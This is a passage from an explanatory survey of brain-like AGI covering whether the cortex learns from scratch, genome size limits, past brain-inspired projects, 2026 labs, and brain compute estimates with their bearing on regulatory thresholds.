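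In adults, body maps in the cortex can be very stable. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three people before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. The scans showed no sign of the lips taking over the hand's part of the map, contrary to what earlier studies had suggested. A program trained on scans from before the amputation could still identify which missing finger a person was trying to move, with 67% to 90% accuracy in the final scans. The study shows that an adult cortex can keep its map after losing its input, but it doesn't show how the map formed.

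### What animals know at birth

Psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think the mind has many specialised faculties, each shaped by natural selection for a task such as language or judging other people. This view is known as evolved modularity. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, models early thought as a set of structured theories about objects and other minds, and thinks infants need some of this structure to learn as quickly as they do. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe most of their abilities to inherited wiring, which also lets them learn quickly. Other writers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex resembles a network already trained on related tasks.

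Byrnes disagrees with all of them. He complains that Zador treats the brain as a single system and never considers that the cortex might differ from the brainstem. A foal can walk within hours of birth, but that does not mean the ability is built into its cortex. If Byrnes is right, the brainstem and hypothalamus must produce every useful behavior that a newborn has not learned. He cites Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over an infant's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it gradually over the first year and beyond.

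Newborn behaviour is hard to interpret. Two respected books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may just be excited. Older infants have had time to learn, since a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds. Even when a behaviour is real and unlearned, experimenters still have to find out which part of the brain produces it.

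Learning can also begin before birth. In many mammals, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes can see, and disrupting them disturbs the development of the visual cortex. A cortex that learned from these waves would be learning from scratch by Byrnes's definition, even though the waves are genetically programmed. An engineer could do something similar by training a network on artificial images before showing it real ones. Allowing for this early learning makes Byrnes's hypothesis more flexible but harder to test, because there is no clear moment when the brain stops being built and starts to learn.

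Byrnes is confident that the cortex learns from scratch mainly because, by assuming it does, he has found satisfying explanations for many facts about the brain and behaviour. That gives him a reason to keep using the hypothesis, but it should persuade other people less, since he is judging his own explanations.

### Differences between areas and the MICrONS map

The structure of the cortex varies under a microscope. Some parts have three layers of cells and others have six or more, and the motor cortex has few of the small cells that fill the main input layer of visual cortex. A widely used map divides each side of the human cortex into 180 areas. Byrnes regards these variations as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that three-layered cortex shades into the six-layered kind and that the cortex in between works too, which would be surprising if the two kinds ran unrelated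 programs. But a gradual change in anatomy could produce large differences in what areas compute.

In 2025, the MICrONS project published the most detailed evidence on cortical wiring. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of that cortex and traced the connections. The map contains about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million synapses. Neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to connect than their positions alone would predict, and this held across layers and neighbouring visual areas. The researchers found similar patterns in small artificial networks that had learned to classify images.

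A wiring rule shared by several visual areas fits well with uniformity and simplicity. But the map covers only visual cortex, so it does not show whether the areas for planning or movement follow the same rule. It also comes from an adult mouse, whose neurons may have connected this way through learning, growth or both. A comparison with newborn mice that had never seen anything would be a better test of learning from scratch. The map also shows that inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, connect to particular types of cell, a pattern that a model with interchangeable neurons would leave out.

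Wack (2026) disputes simplicity in another way, arguing that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans have four different architectures for sending feedback through the brain, and that scaling up one does not produce the next. He also reports that, of ten mammal species, only humans depart from a shared rule for the density of ion channels in cortical neurons. If he is right, a project that copied a mouse's cortex and enlarged it would fall short of human intelligence. His division into four architectures is a theoretical proposal, though, and no one has built them to compare.

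### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome limits what an animal can inherit. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each takes one of four forms and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte.

The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. A full wiring list would go through the neurons in order and record the target of every synapse. It takes about 34 bits to pick out one neuron from 16 billion, because 2³⁴ is about 17 billion. The list would therefore need

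10¹⁴ × 34 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 500,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even if each neuron connected only to its nearest 100,000 neighbours, so that an entry needed about 17 bits, the list would still be over 250,000 times too long. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses, the list would need only about 63,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million.

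People therefore cannot inherit a list of their cortical connections. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) concludes that they instead inherit compact rules of growth, and neural activity and experience then refine the wiring. Such rules could still be detailed. If the genome recorded how likely each of the 3,313 subclusters in Siletti's survey of brain cells was to connect to every other, the table would have about 11 million entries. At 8 bits each, they would take up 88 million bits, which is less than 2% of the genome and would fit even if only a tenth of the genome were functional.

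Byrnes uses the same limit to argue that some wiring must be random. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations, and the genome could hardly specify each one's inputs. If the mixing is random, the neurons that receive the mixed signals have to learn what they mean. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in how their equivalent cells are wired. The argument works best for the cerebellum. Some areas of cortex lack granule cells, and random wiring in one layer does not rule out inherited structure in another.

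Several groups have tested how much a small "genome" can pass on to an artificial network. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes two designs in which a small network generates the connection strengths of a much larger one. In the first, the small network sets each strength exactly, loosely imitating how molecules on growing neurons match those on their targets. In the second, it gives a range of likely values, from which the program picks at random. Both designs give the large network useful abilities before it learns anything for itself.

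*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compares networks generated in this way with networks trained directly. One task was to determine whether a count was odd or even, and another was to remember a stimulus and compare it with a later one. The generated networks did as well as the directly trained ones on both tasks, and their wiring was far more compressible. In *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021), simulated evolution instead passes on simple rules for changing connections, which each network uses to learn during its lifetime.

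A small genome can therefore transmit either useful knowledge or a way of learning it, so the arithmetic does not settle the dispute between Byrnes and the supporters of evolutionary pretraining. These experiments used simple tasks, so it remains unknown whether knowledge of faces or grammar would compress equally well.

### What each answer means for a builder

If all three claims are true, researchers could work out the algorithm in one patch of cortex, run many copies and train them together. They would still need to understand the striatum and write a set of innate drives.

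If the cortex learns from scratch but is not uniform, the project would need several algorithms, or one algorithm with many settings, but it could still train the whole cortex. Byrnes expects engineers to copy much of the large-scale wiring from published neuroscience and leave some out, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. But Makin and Krakauer report that most patients who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities. Children who do regain normal language often use areas of the right hemisphere that already take part in language in healthy people, so a builder should be cautious about treating any area as optional.

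If the cortex inherits useful content, developers need a substitute for evolution. They could pretrain the network on video and text, evolve its starting values in simulation, or write some of the structure by hand. Pretraining looks easiest, since developers already do it on a large scale, but text and video may not provide everything that evolution did.

The answer also affects how a programmer could attach rewards to learned ideas, which is the job Byrnes gives to thought assessors. If a body-recognising area develops in roughly the same place even in people who have never seen a body, genes might be able to connect a drive directly to that area. A project could imitate this by training one module to recognise people before the rest of the system starts learning. The connection might become unreliable if the module kept learning, and the method would be hard to extend to an abstract goal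 such as curing Alzheimer's disease.

Early failures could show that a design lacks something the brain inherits:

| What goes wrong | What may be missing |
|---|---|
| The same code learns vision well but makes no progress at planning, even with much more data. | Different algorithms or settings for different areas |
| The system learns about solid objects, but only after vastly more experience than an infant needs. | Inherited assumptions about space, objects or causes |
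| It predicts video accurately but pays no special attention to faces, hands or speech. | Built-in detectors and rewards that direct learning |
| It does so little at first that it never gets the experience it needs. | Reflexes and an innate drive to explore |

Each of these failures could also come from a programming error, a network that is too small or poor data. A project can check by adding the structure it suspects is missing and comparing the result with an otherwise identical system that gets more training instead. If a system needed a thousand times a three-month-old's waking experience to match the infant, that would be roughly 4 billion seconds, or more than a century. A computer might get through that quickly in simulation, but a robot learning in the real world could not.

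## How closely to copy the brain: past projects and present ones

Once a project has decided what its system should learn for itself, it has to choose how much biological detail to copy. Some engineers have reproduced mental functions such as memory and decision-making in ordinary computer code. Others have built programs around a principle from the cortex, and a few have simulated the neurons themselves. None of these approaches has produced general intelligence, but they ran into different obstacles, and knowing those obstacles can help a new project choose.

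### Cognitive functions: ACT-R, Soar and Leabra

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes from which a programmer can build many different agents. Two of the best known are ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, and Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s. ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour and Soar for building general AI agents, but *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) shows that they share most of their structure.

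Both architectures have a working memory for the current situation and goals, a long-term store of facts and experiences, and a store of skills written as rules, each with conditions and actions. On every cycle, the program finds the rules whose conditions match working memory and selects one step to carry out. In models of people, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Neither architecture has a separate module for planning or language, so complex thought has to come from long chains of these steps.

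Suppose Soar controls the robot from the corridor example, and its battery is low when it reaches the junction. Its rules propose turning left and turning right but don't favour either. Soar treats this as an impasse and opens a substate, a temporary workspace for deciding between them. There it can simulate each turn and find that the left one leads to the charger. Soar then writes a new rule that favours turning left at this junction when the battery is low, so the robot doesn't have to work it out again. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) compares this to a program updating its own source code. It also lists uses of cognitive architectures in robotics, military simulation and tutoring software.

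In this example, a programmer has already given the robot the symbols "junction", "charger" and "low battery", and the rules for imagining a turn. Soar can combine these in new ways, but it would need another system to discover from camera images that chargers exist. Supplying this knowledge by hand takes a lot of work in every new field, which is a large part of why such architectures did not develop into general intelligence. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) adds that agents built on ACT-R, Soar and similar architectures demonstrate only some of the abilities those architectures have in theory.

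Randall O'Reilly's Leabra is closer to biology. It uses networks of simplified neurons, and its models give different networks the jobs of the cortex, the hippocampus and the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. In the original version, a network first settles on what it expects and then on what actually happens. The error-correcting part of its learning rule changes the connection between a sending neuron with activity x and a receiving neuron with activity y:

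change = rate × (xy with the outcome − xy with the expectation)

If x stays at 0.8 and y rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the outcome arrives, a learning rate of 0.1 strengthens the connection by 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.032. This change depends only on the activity of the two neurons that the connection joins. Language models learn by calculating an error at the output and sending corrections back through every layer. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this in the same way.

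*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) describes a newer rule that compares averages over shorter and longer periods. It also reports that more than 40 models have used the same equations and parameters. Since the researchers did not have to retune the method for each result, this is good evidence that it is general. But a collection of models that each explain one ability is still far from a single agent that has them all. *Leabra7* (2018) presents a Python version that learned standard machine-learning tasks but was still too slow to run large cognitive models.

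One idea from this line of work spread much further. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and O'Reilly argued that the hippocampus learns quickly and then replays experiences to the slower cortex, so that new memories do not overwrite old ones. DeepMind's researchers cited the paper when they added replay to their Atari program.

### Principles of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins founded the company Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to turn the idea of a common cortical algorithm into software. Its main product was Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), which learns sequences. Suppose one tune contains the notes A, B, C, D and another contains F, B, C, G. To predict the note after C, a program needs a record of how the tune began. HTM gives each note a column of cells and uses different cells in the column for the same note in different tunes. The cells predicted from earlier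 notes fire first and silence their neighbours. If the note was not predicted, the whole column fires, which marks the note as a surprise.

HTM learns after every input, so it does not need a separate training period. In 2016 Numenta tested how well it could predict the number of taxi passengers in New York. HTM did about as well as a standard recurrent network, and it adapted faster when the researchers altered the daily pattern. The company also sold software that used HTM to spot unusual behaviour in computer servers.

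These were useful results on simple streams of data. HTM never became competitive at recognising images, and most of its published successes used a single level, despite the "hierarchical" in its name. It also had no reward or goals, so it could predict what would happen next but had no basis for choosing actions. Numenta later made conventional networks run faster by using one of HTM's principles, that only a small share of neurons should be active at once.

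George left to co-found Vicarious, which wanted to build vision systems that learn from few examples. In 2013 the company announced that its software could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, with up to 90% accuracy. It did not publish a full account until 2017, in the journal *Science*. There it reported reading whole strings of characters correctly 66.6% of the time on Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo's test and 57.1% on PayPal's. Security researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve it 1% of the time, so the software broke all four. The results were well below the 2013 figure, though the tests may have differed.

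Vicarious's program represents the outline of a letter separately from its surface. Connections between neighbouring parts of an outline, loosely based on those in visual cortex, keep the shape continuous as it bends. When letters overlap, the program searches for the set of whole letters that best explains the image. The program learned from clean pictures of single characters. Vicarious estimated that a conventional network needed a training set about 50,000 times larger. The conventional network was more accurate, at about 90% on reCAPTCHA, but its accuracy fell to 38% when the researchers widened the gaps between letters by 15%.

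Copying the cortex therefore gave Vicarious efficiency and robustness, but not the highest score. In 2014 a Google team had reached 99.8% on the hardest class of reCAPTCHA with an ordinary neural network and millions of examples. Such data was cheap for a large company, so the rest of the industry had little reason to switch. Vicarious had also built a lot of knowledge about outlines and surfaces into its design, and it was unclear how to extend this to language or planning. The company moved into industrial robots, and Alphabet, Google's parent, bought it in 2022.

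### How two recent systems learn

George's later work on cognitive maps uses an idea like HTM's columns. Suppose a robot goes round a loop and passes a window, a door, a plant and then a second door that looks exactly like the first. A model with one state for each sight learns that a door leads to the plant half the time and to the window half the time. It gives a full lap a probability of

1 × ½ × 1 × ½ = ¼

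Three laps have a probability of only (¼)³ = 1/64, although the route never changes.

George's model, the clone-structured cognitive graph, has several hidden copies of each sight, called clones. If one clone of "door" always follows the window and another always follows the plant, every step has a probability of 1, and so do the three laps as a whole. The model learns which clone to use, starting with random probabilities for moving from one clone to another. It estimates which clones would best explain the robot's record, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. Each round either raises the probability of the whole record or leaves it unchanged, but the model can still end up with a poor map.

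The full model also includes the robot's actions. It learns the probability that an action will lead from one clone to another, so it can search for a series of actions that reaches a goal. If someone blocks a path, the programmer can set the probability of moving along it to zero, and the model will find a detour without more training. In a 2021 paper, George and colleagues showed that the model could learn the layout of rooms in which many places looked the same. It could also join two overlapping rooms into one map after visiting them separately. Some of its clones behaved like cells in the mouse hippocampus that respond only on a particular lap of a track.

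This is a small working version of one ingredient of brain-like AGI, a world model that an agent can use for planning. It can only handle a limited list of sights, so another program has to turn camera images into symbols first. With 1,000 sights and ten clones of each, the model would have 10,000 states and up to 100 million possible transitions for every action. The programmers choose the goal, so the model has nothing like innate drives.

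The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Numenta, studies how the cortex might recognise objects through movement. Its open-source system, Monty, consists of modules loosely based on cortical columns, the small vertical units that Mountcastle thought might all work alike. Each module receives input from a small patch of a sensor and learns models of whole objects, storing the features found at each location.

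Suppose a simulated finger touches a curved surface. A module lists every object and orientation that could explain the sensation, and the objects might include a mug, a bowl or a tin. The finger then moves five centimetres to the left. For each possibility, the module calculates where on the object the finger should now be and what it should feel. If the finger meets a handle, the mug becomes much more likely. Several modules that touch different parts of the object can also vote, which lets them identify it in fewer movements.

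The project's researchers have tested Monty in simulation on a standard set of 77 household objects. It learns each object from relatively little experience and can add new ones without losing those it already knows, because it stores a separate model of each. It also estimates an object's orientation. But much of this testing used rigid, stationary objects, and the list of possible objects and orientations grows with everything Monty learns. No one has yet shown that the same method can learn a subject such as law or chemistry, though Hawkins's theory predicts that it can.

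### Neurons and circuits

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo presented in 2012, uses 2.5 million simulated neurons to produce behaviour. The neurons are in groups that correspond to brain regions such as the prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. Spaun receives images of digits and responds by writing with a simulated arm. Its eight tasks include copying a digit, remembering a list, counting, and completing a simple pattern like those in intelligence tests, and it can switch between them without any change to the program.

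Eliasmith's team had chosen the eight tasks in advance and calculated most of the connection strengths mathematically, so Spaun did not learn its skills as a child would. It could not learn a very different task by itself. It was also slow, needing about two and a half hours of computing for each second of simulated time. Spaun shows that spiking neurons can carry out a design that people already understand, but brain-like AGI would have to go beyond what its designers put in.

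Henry Markram took the opposite approach in the Blue Brain Project, which he started in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. His team wanted to reproduce brain tissue in as much biological detail as possible and see how it behaved. In 2015 they published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They had measured only a small fraction of the connections and used statistical rules to fill in the rest. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it had no body, no task and nothing to learn. The project ended in 2024.

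Markram said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening a boycott. They objected to how the project was run and to its narrow focus, and many thought simulating the whole brain was premature. After a mediator largely agreed with the critics, the project changed its management and focused more on shared research tools.

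The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €607 million, without having simulated a human brain. It produced detailed brain atlases, software for modelling epilepsy in individual patients, and an online research platform called EBRAINS. It also supported SpiNNaker, a machine in Manchester with about a million processor cores for simulating spiking neurons. These results are worthwhile, but neuroscientists could have sought funding for most of them without promising an artificial brain.

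Supporters of detailed simulation argue that no one knows which biological details matter, so it is safest to include them all and remove the unnecessary ones later. But it is hard to tell whether such a simulation is right, because it has a vast number of settings and many combinations of them can produce similar electrical activity. If the model also has no task to perform, its builders cannot tell a harmless error from one that prevents learning. Byrnes's approach avoids most of this detail but depends on someone finding the brain's learning algorithm. Simulations might help with that even if they aren't the final product.

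Researchers have learned little from the size of a simulation alone. In 2012 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha used one of the world's largest supercomputers to simulate a network of 137 trillion synapses and 530 billion neurons, compared with about 86 billion neurons in the human brain. It ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so one simulated second took nearly 26 minutes. The team was testing a computer architecture. The network's neurons were highly simplified, and it did not think or behave like a person. The researchers said they had not built a realistic simulation of a human brain.

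### The field in late 2026

Most of the newer projects copy the brain's principles rather than its neurons, and they have much more money than the companies that tried this in the 2000s.

| Organisation | What it copies | Money | Results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astera Institute | Principles of the cortex, including any its own neuroscientists discover | Over $1 billion for AGI and $600 million for neuroscience, over a decade | Earlier work by its leaders; new experiments still at the planning stage in March 2026 |
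| Flourish | Cortical columns and the brain's low energy use | $500 million, at a reported $2.5 billion valuation | None announced with the funding in June 2026 |
| Thousand Brains Project | Columns that learn objects through movement | Grants, including one from the Gates Foundation | Recognition of 77 household objects in simulation |
| AMI Labs | No brain circuit; an agent with a world model and planning | About $1 billion in its first round | Research papers on world models |
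| Ineffable Intelligence | No brain circuit; an agent that learns from reward | $1.1 billion, at a $5 billion valuation | None announced by September 2026 |

Astera has funded AGI research since 2020. Its co-founder Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, announced a larger commitment in February 2026. Dileep George runs the AGI division and the neuroscientist Doris Tsao leads the neuroscience, according to McCaleb's *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026). George brought Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla with him from Google DeepMind to develop world models for long-term planning. George hoped to have 30 researchers within the year, according to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026).

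Tsao is known for working out how the brain represents faces. Astera says that her new programme will test whether the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as we build sentences from words. Her team plans to record from many neurons, then stimulate them in new combinations to create or change what the subject perceives. If they activate the neural code for an apple and the animal responds as though it has seen one, that would be strong evidence that they understand the code. They could then try to use the same rules in an AI.

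Byrnes also works at Astera, but his concerns are far from those of the builders. Of the six research problems listed in Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the only one about reward is how an agent can tell which actions led to a rare reward. The list leaves out what the agent should find rewarding. McCaleb expects brain-inspired systems to be easier to understand and align, but understanding how a system learns would not settle what its reward function should be.

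Flourish is a company founded in 2025 by the former Amazon executive Rob Williams and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, reports that Bezos provided about a fifth of the funding round. Flourish plans to study cortical columns in its own laboratory with electron microscopes. By its figures, a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain, and the company hopes to cut that energy use by more than a factor of ten. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years and wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then.

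LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing the kind of agent he described in 2022. The company says its world models predict an abstract summary of what will happen and ignore unpredictable details. A model for a self-driving car, for instance, might predict that a cyclist will turn without predicting how every leaf on a nearby tree will move. The agent's plans would have to stay within safety limits.

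In October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero published evidence for one part of this approach. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* that they found a small model trained on good data represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. This supports LeCun's view that the right training can matter more than size, but a complete agent also needs goals and the ability to plan. The French Tech Journal's *Observatory* describes related papers on robotics, finance and driving, and says it is not yet clear whether one framework can cover them all.

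David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that three of the new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company chose Google Cloud in June 2026 to supply computing power for what Ineffable calls "superlearners".

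Although AMI and Ineffable do not try to copy the brain, they may come closer to brain-like AGI, as Byrnes defines it, than some projects that do. His main test is whether the whole system learns from reward and plans with a learned world model. HTM resembled the cortex but did neither. Anyone monitoring dangerous projects should therefore look at how a system learns and chooses its actions, because searching for companies that mention neuroscience would miss some of the most relevant ones.

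Other laboratories share an aim with these projects but not necessarily their design. In *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and computing power. The brain is efficient in both respects, but an AI system could learn efficiently in some other way.

### Telling a working principle from a promise

A principle that works should help with tasks its inventors did not have in mind. AlphaZero's learning method worked for chess, Go and shogi with almost no changes beyond the rules of each game. Spaun's eight tasks are weaker evidence of such a principle, because its designers had planned for all of them. An outsider can test whether a principle extends to new tasks by choosing one after the programmers have finished and counting how much code they have to add.

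It also helps to know whether the part copied from the brain caused the result. The fairest comparison gives two systems the same data and computing power and changes only that part. Vicarious's test with wider gaps between letters was useful because it showed a specific weakness that Vicarious's design was meant to avoid. LeCun and Balestriero's comparison is harder to interpret on this point, because the small model's training data may explain the result as much as its design does.

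Small demonstrations can be misleading if a method needs much more computation as the task grows. George's maps and Monty both work well on a limited number of places or objects. Better evidence would be a series of tests, each perhaps ten times larger than the last, with accuracy and computation reported for each. Evidence of this kind persuaded many sceptics of conventional neural networks, which kept improving as researchers gave them more data and larger machines.

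Developers should also say in advance what would count as failure. Tsao's experiment has a fairly clear test, which is whether her team can produce the perceptions they predict. Deutscher reports a date for Flourish's breakthrough and a goal for its power use, but no measure of what its models should be able to do. Astera judges its AI by tasks on which people still do much better than existing systems. That is sensible, provided Astera repeats the comparison when it reports a result, because language models may have learned the task by then.

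Large investments are weak evidence about whether an approach will succeed. Ineffable's valuation shows that investors trust Silver and his team, who have produced remarkable systems before, but it doesn't show whether their new approach works. A lack of published results is also hard to interpret. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that an AMI vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its products. A laboratory that publishes nothing may have no useful results, or it may have a result that it is keeping from its rivals. Anyone responsible for safety would need access to its tests to find out which.

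## How much computing power it would need, and what follows for control

Governments can track the largest AI projects partly because those projects need huge data centres. Tracking brain-like AGI this way would work only if it also needed a lot of computing power. No one has built such a system, so most estimates of its computing needs start from the human brain.

### Estimating the brain's computation

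Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division by a computer. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. His answer estimates how much computing power would be enough, but a design more efficient than the brain's might need less.

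His main method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals across synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal on the neuron that receives it:

low estimate: 10¹³ signals × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP per second

high estimate: 10¹⁵ signals × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

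Working out whether each neuron fires adds a similar amount of computation. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within the same range and that slower chemical signals add little. Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a simulation needs. One group used a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and a whole brain modelled that way might need 10²¹ FLOP per second.

Another method compares part of the brain with an artificial network that does a similar job. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that this task takes up 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He then multiplies by 100 because human vision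 is better than the program's, and gets 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. He calls some of these inputs "very made-up", and the same method applied to the retina gives estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰.

Physics suggests an upper limit on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts (joules per second), so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP erased one bit, the brain could do at most that many FLOP per second. This limit isn't strict, because the brain may not work by anything like FLOP, and in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits.

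Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

Later estimates have not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number and raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶ on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) counts differently and gets between 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), most of the disagreement is about which events in a neuron count as operations, a question with no standard answer. Emulating a particular brain, which brain-like AGI does not require, could take far more computing power. The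 *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰.

### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he favours the lower end of Carlsmith's ranges and allows one FLOP per signal. He thinks even this is too much, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not have to imitate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes would therefore divide the estimate by perhaps 100, though he gives no calculation for this figure.

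Byrnes's bound is close to the speed of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs that can do about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. He gave a 75% chance that one PC with this card could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making the program efficient.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. A reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and in 2024 Byrnes raised his upper estimate to 100 gigabytes. That much information would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. He kept his probabilities the same, partly because he thinks a brain uses only a small part of its knowledge at any moment.

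Jacob Cannell thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of memory. A commenter on Byrnes's post made a related argument about running one. Graphics cards are fastest when they multiply large, full grids of numbers, but most neurons in the brain are not connected to each other, so most of the grid would be zeros. Because a card would waste most of its work on these zeros, the commenter put the real requirement at about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The card would also have to keep fetching connection strengths from memory, whereas the brain stores each one at the synapse that uses it. The commenter concluded that one brain would need about 100 cards. A small company could afford that many, so this criticism weakens the case for an AGI on a home computer much more than the case for one in an ordinary office.

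### Training for thirty years

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that Carlsmith did not estimate the cost of training. One simple way to do so is to add up all the computation in a person's first thirty years, which last about 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The thirty-year total is less than developers already use to train language models. Training GPT-4 in about 2022 took OpenAI 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a figure Byrnes cites in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, 500 times the thirty-year total.

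It is also below the thresholds lawmakers have chosen. Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The comparison changes completely at either end of Carlsmith's range:

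| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | Thirty-year total (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold | Cost at 2025 prices | Time on 1,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | One thousandth | About $7,000 | 3 hours |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | One tenth | About $700,000 | 12 days |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | Ten times | About $70 million | 3 years |

The costs are based on an estimate by a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who put 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000 and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. The times assume that each H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, runs continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so real training would take longer.

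The sum covers one successful run and leaves out the failed ones. It also assumes that the AI learns as much from its experience as a person does. People hear perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, while the largest language models train on about 10¹³ words or word fragments, according to *Hostages* (2026). The brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but the first program to use its methods might learn much less efficiently. If the cortex inherits useful content, a thirty-year total also leaves out what evolution did to produce it, and some of that might have to be added.

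The ratio of training computation to use appears to be much higher for language models than for people. Byrnes calculates that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap, except that the algorithms are different. If brain-like AGI resembled language models in this respect, training it would be far beyond the means of a small group.

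### Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeoff

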